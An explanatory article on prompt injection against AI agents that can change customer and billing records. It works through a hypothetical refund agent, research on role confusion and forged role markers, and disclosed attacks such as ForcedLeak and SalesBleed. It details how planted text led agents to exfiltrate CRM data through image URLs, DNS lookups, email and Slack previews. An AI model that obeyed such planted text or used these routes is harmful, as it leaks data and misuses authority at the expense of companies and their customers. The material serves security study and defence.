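# Prompt injection and instruction-hierarchy failures in AI agents with write access to business systems

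## How an AI agent acts on customer and billing records

In a prompt injection attack, someone with no authority over software built around a language model writes instructions into text the model will read, and the model acts on them. If the software only answers questions, the result is a bad answer. But many companies now connect language models to systems that hold customer details and move money, where the same attack can issue a refund or replace a bank account number. Developers try to prevent this partly with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source to settle conflicts. Models follow the hierarchy imperfectly, and failures matter more when a model can change records as well as read them.

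### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a database or send a message by itself. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, reads the result and continues until a task is done. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, labels each part and carries out the actions.

The model's input is a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages hold the model's own output, and tool messages hold the output of other programs. The application sets these labels, and the model cannot correct them if the application mislabels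 a message. OpenAI also describes the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A developer can therefore paste a stranger's email into a user message, which gives it a user's authority, whereas text in a tool message has no authority by default. The meaning of the labels also varies between interfaces. In the one that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents, a tool's output is returned inside a message whose role is "user", and a separate field marks it as a tool result.

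The model acts by emitting a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software executes. The developer first describes each tool's name, purpose and arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives issuing refunds as an example and suggests grouping tools under names such as "crm" and "billing". (A CRM, or customer relationship management system, is a company's database of leads, customers, deals and contacts.) A call to issue a credit might contain the tool's name, an invoice number and an amount. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The harness reads the request, runs the matching code, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

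Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write this loop down formally. At round $k$ the model sees a context $c_{k-1}$, which holds the instructions, the tool descriptions, the task and everything that has happened so far. It either stops or calls a tool $t_k$ with arguments $x_k$. Running the tool gives

$$(y_k, s_k) = \mathrm{Exec}_{t_k}(x_k, s_{k-1}),$$

where $y_k$ is the output that the model will read next and $s_k$ is the new state of the outside world, including the company's databases. A tool that only looks up a record leaves the state as it was, so $s_k = s_{k-1}$. Write access is permission to call tools that change $s$. Some of those changes are hard or impossible to reverse, and OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples.

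The harness appends each output to the context, so text that enters in round one is still there in round four. Wen and colleagues measured how the timing of an injection affects an undefended agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted instructions. In four-round tasks, the attack succeeded 60.5% of the time when the agent first read the planted text in round one, 15.4% in round two and 5.9% in round three. In three-round tasks, the rates for rounds one and two were much closer, at 40.3% and 35.0%. Tasks in which the agent reads the planted text early may also differ in other ways, so persistence probably explains only part of the gap.

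### A refund agent

Suppose a software company sells subscriptions and has an agent handle refund requests. The agent reads support tickets and CRM records, and it can issue credits, edit records, send email and change payout bank details. The company uses those bank details to pay commissions to resellers and to send refunds that cannot go back to a card.

| Tool | Access | Credentials the harness uses |
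|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Read | The agent's own service-desk account |
| Read customer record | Read | The agent's own CRM account |
| Edit customer record | Write | The same CRM account |
| Issue credit | Write | A billing-system key valid for every customer |
| Change payout bank details | Write | The same billing key |
| Send email | Write | The company's support mailbox |

None of these credentials belongs to the person who wrote the ticket. This is a design choice, and commercial products offer other options. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) describes service-desk software in which an agent by default runs as whoever invoked it, with that person's roles. An administrator can instead give the agent a dedicated "AI user" with fixed roles, so it can complete a task that needs high privileges even when someone with low privileges starts it. In Copilot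 Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent's builder can attach their own credentials, which the agent then uses for everyone who talks to it. Copilot Studio enables both this option and the use of each end user's own credentials by default.

An agent can use a user's identity only if a user is present. Microsoft warns that if an administrator forbids stored credentials, agents triggered by a schedule or a background event fail because nobody is there to sign in. According to an answer on Trailhead, the learning and community site of the CRM vendor Salesforce, the company's own agents have no human session to inherit on email and public chat, so they run as a dedicated agent user. The refund agent works from email and web forms, often at night, so it has its own accounts.

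The permissions a company gives an agent's account determine what the agent can reach. Salesforce's *Headless Doesn’t Mean Ungoverned* points out that an outside agent connected to its CRM has the same permissions to create, read, update and delete records as the authenticated user. An agent with the permission set of a customer service representative can therefore access billing data, internal notes and the sales pipeline, whether or not its task involves them.

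Who can write the text that the agent reads is a separate matter from who can log in.

| Text the agent reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Refund policy, in the developer message | The company's developers |
| Ticket subject, body and attachments | Anyone who fills in the support form or emails the support address |
| Sender's name on the ticket | The same person |
| Contact and company name in the CRM | Anyone who fills in the "contact sales" form, and staff |
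| Earlier emails filed in the CRM | Anyone who has written to the company |
| Notes on the customer record | Staff, and the agent itself |
| Invoices and payments | The billing system, apart from names and addresses that customers typed |

Most rows contain untrusted text, which is any text in the model's input that someone without authority over the agent could have written. Businesses commonly accept such text. For example, Salesforce's guide to support cases describes website forms that customers use to submit cases and email addresses that automatically turn each incoming message into a case. Researchers have disclosed attacks on commercial CRM products that began in fields like these.

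In a routine case, a customer writes that the company charged her twice for March. The harness starts the loop by giving the model the refund policy and the ticket number. The model calls one tool to read the ticket and another to read her record, where it finds two identical payments. It requests a credit on the second invoice, and the harness sends that request to the billing system with the billing key. The billing system accepts it. The model then requests an email telling her about the credit, and stops.

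The agent was supposed to act on the ticket, because an agent that ignored every request in a ticket would never refund anyone. Under OpenAI's rule for tool output, the model should disregard instructions there unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. The refund policy gives customers a little authority. A customer may ask for a refund on her own invoice, but she may not decide which tools run, set the amount, or name another customer's account. The company wrote these limits in English prose, and the model has to apply them to whatever wording a ticket contains.

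### Direct and indirect injection

Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters built into the model. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a visitor's form entry as a command.

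An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model. If the software company let visitors chat with its agent, a visitor who told it to forget the refund policy would be attempting a direct injection. An injection is indirect when the attacker leaves the text in something the model will later retrieve, such as a ticket or a company name in the CRM. The person whose task triggers the attack may then be an innocent employee.

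In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the person writing the prompt. Earlier work had assumed that the two were the same. They argued that an application blurs the line between data and instructions when it feeds retrieved text to a model. They also classified the ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can plant text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or send the text to the target in an email that an assistant will process.

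The researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models that could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look through an address book and store notes. In one demonstration, the assistant read an incoming email containing instructions, consulted the address book and forwarded the instructions to the user's contacts. The researchers had prepared all the content in advance, and no request reached a real system. They also attacked a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding text in a page open in the user's browser. These demonstrations show that the attack works but don't measure how often it succeeds.

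Bing Chat also showed how injection and jailbreaking can overlap. At the time, it ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak but complied when the same kind of text arrived through a web page. An injection can contain a jailbreak, but one aimed at the refund agent seldom needs to. Training a model to refuse requests its maker has forbidden, such as those for weapon instructions, helps against jailbreaks. But issuing credits is the refund agent's job, so the call itself is unobjectionable even when an attacker caused it.

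Wen and colleagues define indirect injection by comparing two runs of the same task, one with only clean tool outputs and one in which a tool output contains planted instructions. An injection has occurred if the sequence of actions or outputs differs. They distinguish between planted text that changes which tools the agent calls, as when a ticket about a double charge leads to a change of bank details, and planted text that corrupts the arguments of an expected call, as when the agent issues a credit for ten times the proper amount. A log that lists only tool names would show the bank change but not the inflated credit. The definition is too broad for counting successful attacks because it also includes cases where the agent spots the planted text and alerts a human.

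### What the attacker can do

The attacker in the refund example can fill in a web form or send an email, but has no account on the company's systems. He knows roughly what the agent does, perhaps from a help page that advertises automatic refunds or from the reply to an honest request. He cannot see or edit the refund policy, choose the agent's tools or watch it work, but he can send another ticket if the first has no effect. He may want a credit he is not owed, a reseller's commissions paid into his own account, a false entry in a record, or a copy of other customers' data.

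These assumptions are modest compared with those in other research on the subject. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes an attacker who controls some content that the agent reads but neither the user's task nor the developer's instructions. This attacker need not know what the task is, but does know how the defence works, including its lists of permitted and protected items. That is the right assumption for testing a defence, though a refund fraudster would usually know less.

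### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the systems architect Norm Hardy told a story he called nearly true, set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's optional debugging output. The staff had also modified the compiler to write statistics on how people used the programming language to a file called STAT in SYSX, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing information, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the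 operating system let it open BILL for writing, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to files there. It could check for BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would gain more. The code had been correct until someone granted the licence.

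Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user who ran it and from its licence, but it could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a particular file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file, BILL, would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

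| Tymshare | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and its harness |
| The user who supplied a file name | The outsider who writes a ticket |
| The file name | The text of the ticket |
| The home files license | The billing key and the CRM account |
| STAT, which the compiler was meant to write | The credit that the customer is owed |
| BILL | Other customers' balances and bank details |
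| The operating system, which checked the compiler's licence | The billing system, which checks the harness's key |

In both cases the request passes the final check, but the resulting action is wrong. The billing system checks that the key is valid but cannot detect that a stranger's ticket prompted the call. Kashyap and colleagues draw the same comparison for agents in general. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on the tool-execution layer to one cause, "principal trust inversion". One person did all the sorting, with no second coder to check it, so the claim that every attack shares this cause deserves some caution.

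An agent is harder to secure than Tymshare's compiler in three ways. The compiler's user controlled only the name of a file, the compiler still compiled whatever name the user gave, and a programmer could list every line where it opened a file. With an agent, the text of a ticket can affect which tool the model calls, how many times and with what arguments, and no line of code marks where that influence enters.

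Tymshare's user had an account, so the compiler could have used his permissions, and the request for BILL would have failed. Someone who submits a ticket has no permissions for the agent to use in this way. If an employee starts the refund agent and it runs under her identity, as it would under ServiceNow's default setting, the agent acts on the planted text with her permissions. That limits the damage to what she could do herself, but the agent still misuses her authority on the attacker's behalf.

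Hardy's remedy also relied on the compiler having separate code for statistics and for debugging, each of which could use its own token. A model has no such separation, because it generates every tool call from a single context that holds the policy, the ticket and the CRM record. If the agent holds a token for every customer's account, the model can still pick the wrong one. The harness, however, is ordinary code and can give the model less authority. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already has. Its example is a refund tool that takes no parameters because the application supplies the order number. OpenAI recommends this to make tool calls more reliable, but it is also close to what Hardy proposed, because the model cannot select another customer's order.

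## Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Roles are supposed to tell the refund agent's model which of the texts in its context may direct it. In the request that the harness sends, each role sits in a field of its own. But He, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Context Gets Root* that software then writes all the messages out as one sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Special tokens mark where each message begins and which role it has. The model therefore receives a role as one more token in the sequence. (Some harnesses also attach the wrong role to a text, which is a separate failure.)

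### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a ticket complains about a double charge and then, a few lines down, tells the agent to change a reseller's bank details. After the agent opens the ticket, the model receives roughly this sequence:

| Order | Tokens | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens a developer message | Software |
| 2 | The refund policy | The company |
| 3 | Marker that opens a user message | Software |
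| 4 | "Handle ticket 4417" | The harness |
| 5 | Marker that opens the model's own output | Software |
| 6 | A call to the tool that reads tickets | The model |
| 7 | Marker that opens a tool result | Software |
| 8 | Ticket body: the customer paid twice for March | An outsider |
| 9 | Ticket body, continued: an instruction to replace a reseller's bank details | The same outsider |
| 10 | Marker that opens the model's next output | Software |

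The model now computes a probability for every possible next token. Its next few tokens may name the tool that issues credits or the one that changes bank details.

To do this, the model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, point out that an ordinary model has one starting vector per token, so the word "refund" begins as the same numbers in the policy and in the ticket. The model's layers then mix information between positions, a step called attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that step into two sums. At a position $c$, such as the last marker in the table, the mixed vector is

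$$\tilde h_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j .$$

$h_j$ is the current vector for token $j$, and $T$ and $U$ are the positions of the trusted and untrusted tokens. $W_V$ is a matrix the model learned in training, and the weight $\alpha_{cj}$ sets how much token $j$ contributes. Both sums use the same matrix, and in a standard model no weight is exactly zero, so row 9 always contributes something to the choice of tool. Developers train models to give little weight to commands that follow a tool marker, but this produces a statistical tendency that no code enforces.

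### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a similar problem. A website that looks up customers by name might build its query by placing the visitor's input between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a database command, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the command as part of the query.

Parameterised queries fix this. The application first sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out which operations it will perform. The application then sends the name separately. Because the operations are already fixed, the database can only compare the name with the names it has stored. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds no match.

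A language model has no separate stages for reading instructions and reading data. To understand a complaint, it has to process the text with the same layers that choose its next tool call. English grammar also doesn't cleanly separate commands from other sentences. For example, "The payout account should be the one below" could be a description or an order.

David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. Inside a language model, he writes, there is "only ever 'next token'", so all attempts to train or prompt a model to separate instructions from data are trying to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because, unlike the classic confused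 deputy, it cannot be fixed. He advises developers to use ordinary software to limit what a model can do after a successful injection, and to avoid language models altogether where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Pant and colleagues tried to turn this kind of argument into a theorem. Imagine someone who inspects one of the model's internal vectors and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

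$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}\bigr),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable. With a distance of 0.98, for example, the best guesser would be wrong 1% of the time.

The theorem does not establish Pant and colleagues' conclusion that perfect prevention is impossible. Policies and tickets share many words, so their starting vectors overlap, but the researchers only assume that the overlap persists in later layers, where surrounding tokens have influenced each vector. Their definition of security also fits the refund agent poorly. It requires the model's decisions to depend on what untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded, so a model that changed bank details for anybody who asked, in any wording, would count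 as secure. The theorem gives a reason to expect that strange encodings will keep working against some models, but it does not show how reliably a model could learn to ignore a plain request.

*ASIDE*, by Zverev and colleagues, partly answers the pessimists by giving the model a signal that outsiders cannot produce by typing. The software rotates the starting vector of every token that comes from data by a fixed amount, so "refund" in a ticket has a different starting vector from "refund" in the policy. Without any training on attacks, this lowered the average success rate of planted instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on the text tasks of one benchmark, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The tests used small models answering single prompts. The results show that developers can make the label on a text tamper-proof, but the model still has to learn how to use the label, and these models learned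 to do so imperfectly.

### Requests the agent should carry out

A tamper-proof label would also leave the refund agent with a harder problem, because some of the text it reads as data contains requests it should grant. Suppose a ticket says "please cancel my subscription", and it arrives as tool output whatever the agent's task is. The sentence is data if a manager has asked the agent to count this week's cancellations, but it is a legitimate request if the agent's task is to handle the ticket and the sender owns the subscription.

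*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) defines the instruction part of a message $m$ as $\psi_I(m, C)$, which depends on the whole context $C$, so the same message can contain an instruction in one context and none in another. The paper's example is an email asking when a company will release its next model. The email contains no instruction for the agent if the user wants a summary of the inbox. But if the user wants the agent to answer new emails, it implies an instruction to reveal the release date, which may conflict with a system message that forbids sharing project details.

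The rule "never obey text in tool output" therefore doesn't work for the refund agent. Under Kariyappa and Suh's definitions, an instruction also conflicts with the hierarchy if it goes beyond what someone with higher authority has authorised. To apply that test, the model has to determine whose subscription the ticket concerns and whether the policy lets a customer ask for this action. With a database, the programmer decides in advance what each field may affect, so no such judgement is needed.

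Models also mistake data for instructions when nobody is attacking them. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, set up a simulated email client and told its model never to act on requests found in emails. When the user asked for a summary, the model sent a confirmation requested in an email about a team-building event. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) attributes many real failures to harmless leftover text, such as to-do notes, formatting hints and system traces.

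### Measuring the separation

The email client example comes from the first attempt to measure how well models keep instructions and data apart. Zverev and colleagues inserted a short, unrelated request into either a model's instructions or the data it was supposed to process. Willison gives a simplified example in *SEP Dataset*. The system message contains an instruction to modernise a passage, which is the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* with a question at the end about the name of the river that runs through London. If "Thames" appears in the output, the model answered the question instead of rewriting it.

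The separation score is the share of requests that a model does not answer when they are in the data, out of those it does answer when they are among the instructions. Over 9,160 test items, GPT-4 scored 20.8%, and seven open models averaged 37.5%. Telling the models which part of the input was data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3% but the open models' average only to 52.6%. Further training raised the open models' average to 95.5%, but it also reduced the share of requests they answered when those requests were among their instructions, from 67.8% to 50.0%.

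These scores are now out of date, and they had flaws at the time. The researchers put the data in user messages, which models learn to obey, so the low scores partly reflect the test's design. GPT-4 also helped write the test items, which may have raised its own score. The rotation in *ASIDE* later raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary models with the same training.

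In early results, the more capable model in several families was worse at separating instructions from data, perhaps because it could both do the assigned task and answer a request contained in the data. *The Curse of Helpfulness* also reports inverse scaling in robustness to distracting instructions, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

### Role confusion

A model may follow a request in text it was only meant to read because it failed to identify where the text came from, or it may have identified the source and followed the request anyway. A score based only on outputs cannot distinguish between these two cases.

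In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside the model for the cause. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its final answer. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

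The next experiment placed user messages from 200 real conversations behind tool markers, which is how a planted command reaches an agent. If the markers determined which role the model perceived, the classifier should have identified the text as tool output. Instead, across four open models, it gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88% and the tool role at most 20%. Text that sounded like a user produced nearly the same internal state as text with actual user markers.

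The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. The researchers planted a command to send out a file of secrets in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They kept the command fixed but framed it in 212 ways, some of which declared that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the classifier rated least user-like and 70% of the time in the most user-like group. The wording changed along with the rating, so the correlation alone does not establish the cause. However, the rating still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role that each framing declared.

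A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning in a model's own style and planted it in outside text. When agents read a web page containing an ordinary fake user command, they sent out the file in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except one, where the rate was 26%. Adding the fake reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In a related chat test, rewording the fake reasoning to remove the model's style while keeping the argument cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues conclude that models that score well on security benchmarks mostly recognise familiar attacks and do not reliably track who wrote a text.

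Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that real role markers can be weak even without an attacker. In *Position, Role or Label?*, they gave 14 open models sets of harmless instructions that could not all be followed, and varied only how each instruction arrived. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or deciding where to write a file, the models followed a policy less often when it came as a real system or developer message than when it came as a user message with a text label calling it the operator's policy. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with reasoning on or off. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that chose between two conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the conflict, so an agent that picks the wrong instruction will seldom leave a warning in its log.

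Confusion about roles is probably not the whole explanation. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested several internal signals on 2,000 attacks against each of two newer open models. They scored each signal by how often it would rank a random attack above a random harmless input, with 0.5 being chance. On one model, a role signal adapted from Ye and colleagues scored 0.82 for attacks that succeeded and 0.63 for attacks that failed, but on the other the two scores were close. A measure of how far attention had moved away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.95 and 0.89 on the two models. Gupta and Tembey also cite a study by Dong and colleagues of one open model, Qwen3-8B. It examined 634 steps where the model had just read an injection and an internal detector had flagged it. In 47.0% of these steps, the model explicitly identified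 the risk but still took an action that did not defend against it.

### Forging the markers

If a role reaches the model as a token, an attacker can try to write that token. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested this by placing a command in tool output and surrounding it with imitations of the target model's markers, so that one part appeared to be a system message and the next a user message. In a second version, they planted an invented conversation in which a user and an assistant discuss and agree on the harmful action. They ran each version with and without the forged markers on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of agents that read planted instructions. The table gives average attack success for six open models.

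| Planted text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Command in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Command with forged markers | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Invented conversation in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Invented conversation with forged markers | 52.3% | 39.0% |

The two rows for the invented conversation are the most useful comparison because only the markers differ. The effect varied greatly between models. Adding forged markers to the command raised the attack success rate on InjecAgent from 0.0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2, whose format has only light separators between messages. Attackers could also target a closed model without knowing its format. Markers copied from OpenAI's open model raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%.

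Attackers can evade a filter that deletes anything resembling a marker from incoming text, the obvious countermeasure and one similar to early attempts to stop SQL injection by neutralising quotation marks. Chang and colleagues altered 10% of the characters in their forged markers to defeat such a filter, and the attack still outperformed plain text on all three models they tested. Unlike a database, which rejects a misspelt command as an error, a language model responds to text that is close enough to a marker, so a filter would have to catch every such string.

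### False claims without commands

An attacker can also use a false claim instead of an instruction. Suppose a ticket says that someone in billing approved a $400 refund on Tuesday and that the money has not arrived. The refund policy tells the agent to issue refunds that billing has approved. If the model accepts the claim, it issues the refund by following only the company's instructions, so even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent the mistake. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they stop a visitor's text from running as a command but don't check whether it is true.

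Schlichtkrull calls this an "attack by content" in *Attacks by Content* (2025), which contrasts two messages on a website that sells airline tickets. One is an instruction telling shopping agents to ignore cheaper competitors. The other is a claim, which may be false, that the site will refund 90% of the price after three days. Either could win the sale, but a detector that looks for hidden commands would miss the second because it contains none. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) adds that false claims can put unsafe values into a tool call's arguments. In the refund case, the agent could call the right tool for the right customer but enter the wrong amount.

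Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 scenarios in which a research agent had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. Without protection, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the attacks. With both a fact-check and a warning about the source, they passed on between 0% and 31.7%. The test measured what an agent tells its user, so it does not show how often an agent would change a record because of a lie. A model with no contrary evidence also had little reason to reject a plausible document.

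The refund agent can check a claim more easily than an agent searching the web, because the company should know whether it approved a refund. The agent can look up the approval in the billing system and ignore any claim about it in the ticket. This works only if neither outsiders nor the agent can write to the approval record. If the agent instead checks the notes on the customer's record, where it had copied the same false claim from an earlier ticket, the claim will appear to be confirmed.

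## Disclosed attacks on CRM and workplace agents

Since mid-2025, security researchers have repeatedly planted text in commercial CRM and office software that got the software's AI agents to hand over company data. The attacks follow a common sequence. An outsider's text enters the system, something leads the agent to read it, the agent uses its permissions to collect data, and the data is sent to a place the outsider controls. Vendors have usually responded by blocking the last step, and later researchers have found other ways to get data out.

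Researchers call most of these attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click a link or open an attachment. An employee often still triggers the attack by doing ordinary work, such as asking the agent about a new sales enquiry.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In June 2025 the security group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that began with an email. The email stayed in an employee's mailbox until she asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. Its wording got past the classifiers that Microsoft used to catch injected text, and Copilot then gathered data that the employee was entitled to see. The head of Aim Labs told The Hacker News that EchoLeak was "the first zero-click AI vulnerability enabling data exfiltration", which means sending data to someone not entitled to it (*Salesforce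 Patches Critical ForcedLeak*, 2025).

The attack sent the data out in the address of an image. When a chat window displays an image, the browser requests it from a server, which receives the full address. If an agent writes an image address that ends in a customer's phone number, the browser sends the phone number to that server when it tries to load the image. The technique was already two years old; Zenity's *Zero Click Attacks When TTPs Resurface Across Platforms* traces it to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent.

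### ForcedLeak

Three months after EchoLeak, the security company Noma published a similar attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with CRM data. The injected text entered through Web-to-Lead, which turns public web form submissions into leads, the CRM's records of possible customers. Noma looked for a field with room for several instructions. Its report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, lists limits of 40 to 80 characters for the name, company and email fields and 42,000 for the description.

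An outsider cannot order the agent to open a lead, so Noma needed a request that an employee might make. It chose a request to check a named lead, answer that person's questions and draft an email with the results. This helped the attacker because it instructed the agent to act on what the lead had written. A request to summarise the lead might have worked less often, but Noma gives no success rate for either.

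The planted text mixed harmless questions with one about the email addresses of the company's other leads. Noma had already found that the agent would answer a question about mixing colours, and concluded that the agent's scope was too loose. The agent could also query every lead's record, though it needed only one to answer a lead.

Noma used an image request to extract the email addresses. Salesforce had a defence against this, a Content Security Policy that limits which domains a page may load images from, but one of the allowed domains had expired. Noma bought it for $5 and set up a server there to log incoming requests. Because the domain was still allowed, the browser requested the image and sent the email addresses with the request.

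Noma reported the ForcedLeak flaw in Agentforce to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. Noma rated its severity 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for software flaws, according to Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025). The rating measures how severe an attack could be, and Noma reported no victims.

Salesforce took back the expired domain, corrected its list, and introduced a second control, Trusted URLs, which stops agents from producing links to domains that an administrator has not approved. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, the starting date was 8 September 2025, and administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Both changes blocked the route by which data left, but neither stopped the agent from following text in a lead.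 Salesforce itself described Trusted URLs as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection".

Salesforce had also begun to restrict what agents could change. An entry for 25 August 2025 in Salesforce's *Security Advisories* lists eight actions that would now require a person's confirmation, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. The company said it was applying this requirement to all of Agentforce's standard actions. Confirmation would not have stopped ForcedLeak, in which the agent only read records and displayed an image.

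### The Capsule findings

In April 2026 another security company, Capsule, disclosed a flaw in Agentforce that it called PipeLeak and one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that it called ShareLeak. Like ForcedLeak, PipeLeak started from a public lead form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that the form accepted any text from people who had not logged in, and that the agent treated instructions there as trusted. This time the agent emailed the lead data out. The fix for ForcedLeak, a list of approved web domains, did not cover this route because it does not restrict who may receive an email.

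ShareLeak used a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for shared documents and internal websites. The attacker's entry imitated a system message, much like the forged role markers in Chang and colleagues' experiments. It led the agent to send customer data to the attacker's email address using its connected tools. Microsoft gave the flaw an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 7.5.

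Capsule told Microsoft about ShareLeak in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. According to Claw Times, the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default when an agent acts by email.

An earlier attack, published by the security company Zenity in July 2025, also used email to extract data. Zenity built a replica of a Copilot Studio agent that the consultancy McKinsey used and Microsoft promoted as a flagship example. The researchers emailed instructions to the replica, and it emailed customer data back. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, describes the result as "full data exfiltration". An agent that answers incoming mail, such as the refund agent, reads the attacker's text as soon as it arrives, so no employee has to ask it anything.

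### SalesBleed

Zenity turned to Agentforce next, publishing SalesBleed on 24 September 2026, almost a year after Noma's report. The injected instructions again entered through a Web-to-Lead form and stayed in the CRM as an ordinary lead until an employee asked Agentforce to process that lead. The record remained there afterwards, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, so each later request about the same lead could also trigger the instructions.

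In Zenity's test environment, the part of Agentforce that handles CRM questions could read the customer accounts table as well as the leads table. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, emphasises that the attack needed no stolen password, because the agent used access it legitimately had. Antipov adds that this access stayed within the rights of the employee who made the request. The attack is another example of the confused deputy problem. Zenity took company names, deal sizes and email addresses, but according to its report, quoted by Poireault (2026) in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the planted text "could have asked for anything" that the agent's query tool could reach.

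Trusted URLs was meant to keep the data in, but its filter mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so Zenity could write an image address that the filter failed to recognise as untrusted. Poireault describes the route as exfiltration through DNS, which translates domain names into the numerical addresses of servers. Before requesting an image, a browser has to look up the server's name, and the lookup goes to a name server that the domain's owner can run. If the name contains a deal size, the owner learns it from the lookup, even if the image never loads.

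According to Antipov, the request carrying the data had sometimes already gone out when Agentforce displayed a notice that security policy had blocked the content. The employee could easily have believed that the defence had worked.

Zenity found a second way to extract data through Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. Slack fetches any link posted in a message to show a preview. When the agent put data into a link and the link appeared in Slack, Slack's servers sent the data to the attacker by fetching the link.

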